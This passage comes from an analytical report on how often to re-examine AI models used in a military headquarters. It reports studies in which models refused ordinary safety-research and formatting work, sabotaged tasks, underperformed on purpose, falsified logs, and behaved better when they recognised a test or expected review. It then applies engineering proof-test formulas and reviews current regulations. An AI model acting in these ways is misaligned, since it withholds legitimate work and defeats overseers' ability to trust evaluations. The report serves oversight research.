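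These figures could be too low or too high for a real examination. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available now, and it had a small budget. But it could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviours that arise diffusely in training are harder to find than planted ones.

Human auditors still seem to add something to automated audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one of Anthropic's regular auditors five models, three of which researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. He had about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts usually identified the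 sabotage, but that evidence was lost when it summarized thousands of them. This was the easy case because the saboteurs didn't try to hide.

False alarms are common too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor had to say whether an unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a hidden quirk. It correctly answered "none" about half the time under two of the prompts, but in only 8 per cent of cases under a third, which forbade the model to deny having a goal. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an auditor always reports a fault when there is one and half the time when there is none. A report of a fault then raises the probability that the model has one from 10 to only 18 per cent. The headquarters should reproduce such a finding before it withdraws a useful model.

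Results can also change because the auditor has changed. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured cheating on impossible programming tasks using Petri, a program in which one model invents scenarios to test another and a panel of models scores the outcome from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor read only the abstract of the paper describing that benchmark. Access to an unrelated code library lowered the scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

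The effects were not consistent for the other two behaviours studied, and each average comes from about 20 runs. But a headquarters that sees its model's score fall from 4.8 to 1.3 between two examinations can conclude that the model has improved only if the auditor, its instructions and its reading material stayed the same.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can also mislead when the model detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, published an experiment on this effect. OpenAI's o3 occasionally stated that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that this awareness tended to make it misbehave less often.

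Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) later traced where such remarks came from, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. During a stage of o3's training that aimed only at ability and came before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced suspicion of a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. The researchers suspect that thinking about how someone will score an answer helps a model score well. If so, developers will find this habit hard to train away.

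Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test of deliberate underperformance, such reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because the model may have adopted better motives or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

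The same concern applies to monitoring, since a model may misbehave where it infers that nobody keeps records. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a setting where storing data is sensitive, and a military headquarters could easily look like one.

The AISI case study, published in April 2026, shows how a model's awareness that it may be in a test can make a good result less reassuring. Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms, so the study reports no sabotage. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never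 mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning. Souly and colleagues accept that their tests might miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident of escaping notice.

Their main countermeasure was to make the simulation more realistic. They studied the requests a real programming assistant sends and rebuilt its instructions and tools inside the simulation. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the new simulated sessions with those from the standard version of Petri, it judged the new ones less test-like 74 per cent of the time. On ordinary tasks, models could hardly tell the simulation from real work. The best model picked out the simulated session 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

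The models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests fairly well, because the task itself was unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the models would be just as likely to take the same task for a test in real use. Reports from the first day of a war would be unusual input for the headquarters model whether examiners or units wrote them.

Realistic material can have side effects. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, the code library raised the judges' realism ratings in two pairings, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. Cheating scores fell in the same two pairings. The lower scores may be more accurate because the test was more realistic, or the library may have distracted the auditor from creating a strong temptation to cheat.

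OpenAI's replays showed that real recorded requests are harder to recognise as tests than staged ones, but the recorded requests include no crisis. The models in Kane and colleagues' five pairs misbehaved only when they expected no review, and limited fine-tuning exposed them without having to convince them that nobody was looking. All these countermeasures lack a measurement of whether, once they are applied, a model misbehaves as often in the test as it would in use. AISI's case study could not provide one because it found no sabotage.

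### Two partial checks

An operator could use this evidence to argue against revalidation. Examiners miss many of the faults that researchers plant and report faults that do not exist, and the models may recognise that they are being examined. A pass therefore makes people very confident in a model they still know little about. A commander who sees a certificate might cut the monitoring staff or connect the supply system to the model, and the headquarters would be less safe than if nobody had examined it.

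The objection is right that a pass can mean little, and no operator should present one as proof of safety. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a harmful hidden disposition. If the examination would find it 58 per cent of the time, as with the best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.5 per cent. With the 22 per cent success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 8 per cent. The calculation is rough because these success rates count naming a behaviour in one of ten guesses, which differs from passing or failing a model.

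But the objection does not help the case for monitoring alone. If the disposition depends on a condition that is absent from the traffic, a clean log leaves the probability at 10 per cent. The examination is also more useful when it finds a fault than when the model passes, since one confirmed fault is enough to restrict the model. The headquarters can limit false comfort by testing the examiners as it tests the monitor. It can slip models with known faults in with the real one, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and print the share of these that the examiners caught next to the verdict.

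The objection is strongest when an operator can remove a danger with less effort than examiners would need to test for it, for example by blocking access to the supply system for a model that doesn't need to place orders.

Revalidation has gaps of its own, and for some failures monitoring is likely to be the only check that works:

| Failure | Headquarters example | Why an examination probably misses it |
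|---|---|---|
| A fault that begins after the examination | The supplier changes the model without notice, or a database link breaks | The fault did not exist yet |
| An odd combination that real work produces fairly often | Two units use the same abbreviation for different places | No examiner would think of writing it |
| Misbehaviour that depends on the request being real | The model is careless only with reports it takes for genuine | The model recognises the test |
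| A new attack | An adversary discovers a phrase that suppresses a report | The examiners did not know the phrase |
| A gradual change in how people use the system | Officers stop opening the original reports | A short exercise with attentive officers does not reproduce the habit |

In simulations, AISI's researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research, although they had not been looking for this. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice in ordinary use, when the researchers asked for help with their own projects. They had asked it once to do some simple formatting on text that described the study's scenarios, and once to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, but they showed that the refusals also happen outside the simulation, which more simulations could not have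 shown.

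## How often to revalidate

A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stand open for years, but it has to close in an emergency. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that staff can hardly tell a stuck valve from a working one while it is open. The fault stays hidden until there is an emergency or a proof test, in which staff deliberately try to close the valve. The usual rule for timing proof tests comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, and from its main international standard, IEC 61508. The headquarters can use the same rule for faults that don't show up in its log.

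### The proof-test rule

Suppose that faults invisible to monitoring arise at an average rate of λ a year, and that examiners test the system every T years and repair whatever they find. A fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it waits half an interval, or T/2 years. The share of time during which the system carries an undiscovered fault is therefore about

λT/2

Suppose that 0.5 new faults a year arise at the headquarters, in the model or in how staff use it, and that monitoring catches 60 per cent of them at once. Both figures are invented. The remaining faults arise at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The headquarters then works with an undiscovered fault 10 per cent of the time if it tests yearly, and 5 per cent if it tests every six months. These percentages are slightly too high because the rule counts overlapping faults twice. The exact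 figure for yearly tests is 9.4 per cent. If the headquarters never tests, the chance of at least one undiscovered fault reaches 63 per cent after five years, even though the monitoring log may show no faults.

The result depends as much on the monitor as on the interval between tests. If monitoring actually catches only 30 per cent of new faults, λ is 0.35, and with yearly tests the system has an undiscovered fault 17.5 per cent of the time.

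Slow repairs also matter. A fuller version of the formula, which Rausand and Lundteigen take from IEC 61508, adds the average repair time R:

λ(T/2 + R)

A headquarters that tests every six months but takes three months to repair faults is no better off than one that tests yearly and repairs them at once. Both have a fault, known or unknown, 10 per cent of the time. Delays of this length are plausible, since a participant in workshops described by Rao and colleagues complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a simple field study. The headquarters can limit the damage by switching off the affected function until the repair is ready.

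*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the simple rule to equipment that has to act at most once a year, and at most twice between tests. The headquarters model handles 2,000 requests a day, but the rule can still apply to faults that appear only with crisis reports, because they do no harm until there is a crisis. If a crisis comes every four years on average and the model has such a fault 10 per cent of the time, the two coincide about once in 40 years. The headquarters does not need the rule for faults that show up every day, because it has its monitor for those.

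The estimate of 40 years is much too optimistic if an adversary knows of the fault and can choose when the crisis comes.

### Tests that miss some faults

We have assumed so far that every test finds every fault. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, this requires a test that reproduces the conditions of real use, reveals all hidden faults and introduces none, and a repair that leaves the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, consider it overly optimistic for many applications to assume that tests reveal everything. Realistic conditions are sometimes too dangerous to create. In *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform, which nobody would want to test by starting a fire. A headquarters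 has the same problem with its summaries, because it can't start a war to test them.

Let c be the share of faults that a test can find, which engineers call its coverage. The others wait for something more thorough, such as a complete overhaul every T₂ years. The share of time with an undiscovered fault becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

If the yearly examination finds 70 per cent of fault types and the rest can go unfound for up to five years, the first group contributes 7 per cent and the second 15, so the total rises from 10 to 22 per cent (about 19 without double counting). Testing twice as often reduces the 22 per cent only to 18.5, while raising the yearly examination's coverage to 85 per cent reduces it to 16.

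Rausand and Lundteigen give an example of equipment that is overhauled every ten years and has yearly tests that find 80 per cent of faults. By their formula, the 20 per cent that the tests miss account for about 70 per cent of the time the equipment spends in a faulty state.

They also point out that coverage can mean two things. It can be the fixed share of faults that the test is able to find, or the probability of finding any given fault each time. The difference decides whether frequent testing helps:

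| What the examination finds | Undiscovered fault with yearly tests | With half-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault | 10 per cent of the time | 5 per cent |
| Each fault with a 70 per cent chance, independently each time | 19 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Always the same 70 per cent of fault types, while the rest wait five years | 22 per cent | 18.5 per cent |

Tests of language models miss faults both by chance and because they leave out the conditions that trigger them. A model that attacks outsiders in 1 per cent of runs will probably pass ten runs, and ten more give examiners another chance to catch it. But if every test report uses the current map grid, repeating the test will never reveal that the model fails on the obsolete one.

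To estimate coverage, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest listing the types of fault, estimating the coverage for each, and weighting it by how common that type is. They split the coverage for each type into two factors: whether the test can reveal such a fault, and whether its result can be trusted. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers the second factor. If the examiners' scenarios include the conditions needed to reveal 80 per cent of faults, and the model behaves as it normally does in 75 per cent of those cases, the coverage is 60 per cent.

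### Small tests between the large ones

Fully closing a valve often means shutting down the plant, so some operators test it by moving it only part of the way, perhaps 15 per cent of its travel. This shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it closes tightly. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that operators can use partial tests to improve safety by keeping the old interval between full tests, or to save money by lengthening it while staying about as safe as before.

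The headquarters could run a set of automated tests every month. If these find half of the faults that monitoring misses, and a full revalidation every year finds the other half, the model has an undiscovered fault 5.4 per cent of the time instead of 10. Or the headquarters could keep that figure at 10 per cent and run full revalidations every 23 months instead of every 12. For an operator who finds full revalidation too expensive, adding monthly tests and extending the interval is a better way to save money than dropping full revalidation.

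But the saving depends on an estimate of coverage, the share of faults that the monthly tests find, and this estimate is easy to get wrong. If the tests find only 20 per cent of the faults, the headquarters with the 23-month interval has an undiscovered fault 15.5 per cent of the time. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic coverage figure.

### The cheapest interval

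How much undiscovered failure is acceptable depends on the harm it does and on the price of preventing it. Let C be the cost of one full revalidation and h the expected harm from an undiscovered fault that lasts a year. Tests every T years cost C/T a year, and the faults that wait for them cost hλT/2. The yearly total is

C/T + hλT/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + hλ/2, is zero, which gives

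T = √(2C/(hλ))

Suppose a revalidation costs $50,000 and an undiscovered fault does $500,000 of harm a year. With λ at 0.2, the cheapest interval is one year, and the yearly total is $100,000, half for testing and half for harm. Intervals of six months and two years both cost $125,000 a year. An interval half or twice as long as the best one therefore costs only a quarter more.

The square root also makes the best interval less sensitive to errors in estimating the harm. If the harm is four times as high as the headquarters thought, the best interval falls from twelve months to six. This helps because nobody can precisely estimate the harm done by a missing fact in a military summary. It doesn't help when the estimate could be a hundred times too low, which is possible if a wrong summary might lead to an attack on the wrong target. The best interval would then fall to about five weeks, and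 it would be more sensible to stop relying on the summaries for such decisions than to revalidate ten times a year.

In the same figures, raising the coverage of a yearly examination from 70 to 85 per cent cut the share of time with an undiscovered fault by 6 percentage points. If running with such a fault costs $500,000 a year, it is worth paying up to $30,000 more for each deeper examination.

Safety standards start from a limit instead of a minimum cost. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a consultancy's guide, quotes IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, which derives the frequency of proof tests from a calculation of the failure probability. If the headquarters will tolerate an undiscovered fault for a share L of the time, the longest interval it can allow is

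T = 2L/λ

Yearly tests are cheaper under the invented figures, but a limit of 5 per cent requires tests every six months. An operator whose mistakes mainly affect other people should probably use the limit, because a calculation of the operator's own costs can easily leave those people out.

### What changes when the weights do not

The best argument against applying the proof-test rule to AI is that a model's weights, unlike valves, do not wear out. If the first examination missed a flaw that was already there, repeating the same tests adds little except another chance to catch behaviour that appears at random. Finding such a flaw requires deeper tests, and the operator has no reason to wait a year to run them.

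New exposure still arises over time, because the model's surroundings and other people's knowledge of it change:

| What changes | Example at the headquarters | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The supplier updates the model, or a technician connects a tool | The staff, if the supplier or technician tells them |
| Its use | Officers start sending in foreign-language reports | Staff who read the log |
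| Published attacks | Researchers describe a new way to hide instructions in a document | Staff who follow the research |
| Elicitation methods | A new technique gets attack code out of a model that had seemed unable to write it | Examiners who follow the research |
| Secret attacks | A hostile force discovers a phrase that suppresses a report | Nobody at the headquarters |

For a model, λ is therefore the rate at which existing flaws become reachable plus the rate at which updates and new settings add flaws. It is unlikely to be constant. One new elicitation method may expose flaws in many models within a week, and then nothing important may happen for months.

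Any change that somebody notices should prompt an immediate test, whatever the date. If the supplier updates the model every January and headquarters examines it every December, a fault that arrives with the update remains for eleven months. Moving the examination to February cuts this to one month at no extra cost. The formula λT/2 doesn't show the difference because it assumes faults arrive evenly through the year.

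But if staff revalidate only after events, an event that nobody notices won't trigger a test. Suppose that four fifths of new faults come with changes that staff notice and test for immediately. The rest still arise at a rate of 0.04 a year, and with the same costs, the cheapest fixed interval for them is about two years and three months. Testing after every known change is therefore a good reason to lengthen the interval, but it would justify ending scheduled tests only if staff noticed every change that mattered, including discoveries that attackers keep secret.

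### Estimating the rate from earlier revalidations

The figure of 0.2 faults a year was invented. An operator can estimate the real rate from successive revalidations, with the examiners counting the faults they found that monitoring had missed. They have to leave out the first revalidation because it covers all the faults that had accumulated before it.

They also have to separate new faults from old ones that the last examination overlooked. If the headquarters keeps a copy of last year's system, with its instructions and tools, the examiners can run this year's tests on it:

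- If last year's system doesn't show the fault, the fault is new and counts towards λ.
- If last year's system shows the fault, but only under an attack or elicitation method that did not exist then, the exposure is new and also counts.
- If last year's system shows the fault under a method that was already available, the last examination missed it. The fault then counts against the examination's coverage.

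A headquarters that rents its model may be unable to do this, because the supplier can withdraw old versions.

If the examiners find N new faults in Y years, they find new faults at a rate of N/Y. This is cλ, so dividing by the coverage gives an estimate of λ:

λ ≈ N/(Yc)

For the cheapest interval, the staff don't need to know the coverage. Faults that the examination cannot find cost the same whatever the interval, so only those it can find affect the choice, and cλ takes the place of λ in the formula:

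T = √(2CY/(hN))

A single headquarters will learn very little this way. If five annual examinations find one new fault, the estimated rate is 0.2 a year and the cheapest interval is again one year. But with only one fault to go on, the true rate could be anything from about 0.005 to 1.1 a year at 95 per cent confidence, so the cheapest interval could be as short as five months or as long as six years.

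Five examinations without a new fault are not much better. The 3/n bound from the calculation for clean records still allows up to 0.6 findings a year (3/5), and at that rate the cheapest interval would be seven months. A few clean examinations therefore give a headquarters little reason to lengthen its interval unless it has other evidence.

Pooling helps here too. If ten headquarters find ten new faults between them in five years, the average is again 0.2 a year for each, but the uncertainty range narrows to about 0.1 to 0.37. The cheapest interval is then between 9 and 17 months, which is precise enough to be useful. This works only if the ten faults are separate events, such as ten unsafe connections to local databases. If all ten headquarters found the same flaw in the weights they share, that counts as one event.

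Even a good estimate describes only the past. Examiners of language models also have far fewer results to work from than the engineers who lengthened the calibration intervals of reactor sensors. The models and test methods change between examinations too, so a sudden rise in findings may only mean that the examiners have improved.

### Intervals in force

Current rules for AI developers contain fixed intervals, but they differ in length and in what a developer has to do:

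| Rule or promise | Longest interval | What is due | Reason for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI | Six months, for a developer's most capable models | An updated report based on a full risk assessment | Capabilities improve and new ones emerge |
| Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315 | One year, from 2028 | An independent audit of the developer's compliance | Verification by someone other than the developer |
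| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Three to six months in version 3.0 | A public report on the risks of its models | Transparency and accountability |

The EU code comes closest to the scheme that the formulas suggest. A company that signs it carries out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and updates its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a change in use, a serious incident with a similar model, and a major improvement in test methods. If the company changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The six-month limit also applies. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount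 of training, much as plant operators test a valve by moving it part of the way.

The code doesn't require a company to repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid. It also waives the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, dispositions and access to tools haven't changed since the last one. This makes sense because weights don't wear out. But an unchanged model can go without a scheduled examination until someone notices a reason for one, and a secret attack gives the company no reason to look.

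The Illinois act requires developers that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own published safety framework, but does not have to retest the model. A developer whose framework doesn't promise re-examination could therefore pass even if nobody had re-examined its model since release. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments for a new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. They also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

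Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that its independent audit requirement goes a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains the requirement as a move away from relying solely on what developers write about themselves. That is a reason to use an outside auditor, but it would apply equally to an audit every six months or every two years.

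Anthropic sets its own interval under a policy it describes as a voluntary framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still provides for these reports and for external review. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an external review and approve the reviewers. As with Illinois, a risk report does not necessarily involve a new round of tests.

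Neither the EU's six-month clause nor the Illinois audit clause bases its interval on a failure rate or a cost. The intervals can still be reasonable. With the invented figures for the headquarters, any interval from six months to two years costs at most a quarter more than the best one, and a round number is easier to enforce than a formula. But the intervals are conventions, and regulators can change them, as the Federal Reserve did when it dropped the annual review for banks' models.

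An operator also cannot simply adopt a developer's schedule. The EU code applies to models and expressly excludes the systems that others build with them, so a developer's report every six months does not cover the headquarters' own database connection or its officers' habits. The headquarters has to choose its own interval for checking those.

Research gives little guidance on how often to revalidate. Participants in the NIST workshops asked "How often should we be re-evaluating?" and whether dates, events or both should determine when to do it. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions. They also cite questions raised in earlier work about what should trigger a new evaluation and whether evaluations should stop once a more powerful model is in use.

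The cost calculation can help decide when to stop examining a model. Suppose the headquarters last examined its model a year ago and plans to replace it. On average the model now has 0.2 undiscovered faults, which do $100,000 of harm a year. A final examination for $50,000 is worth the money only if the model will stay in use for more than six months. The EU code similarly waives the six-monthly update if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. That rule would be cautious for the headquarters with the figures above, but not if an undiscovered fault did ten times as much harm, because the final examination would then pay for itself in 18 days.
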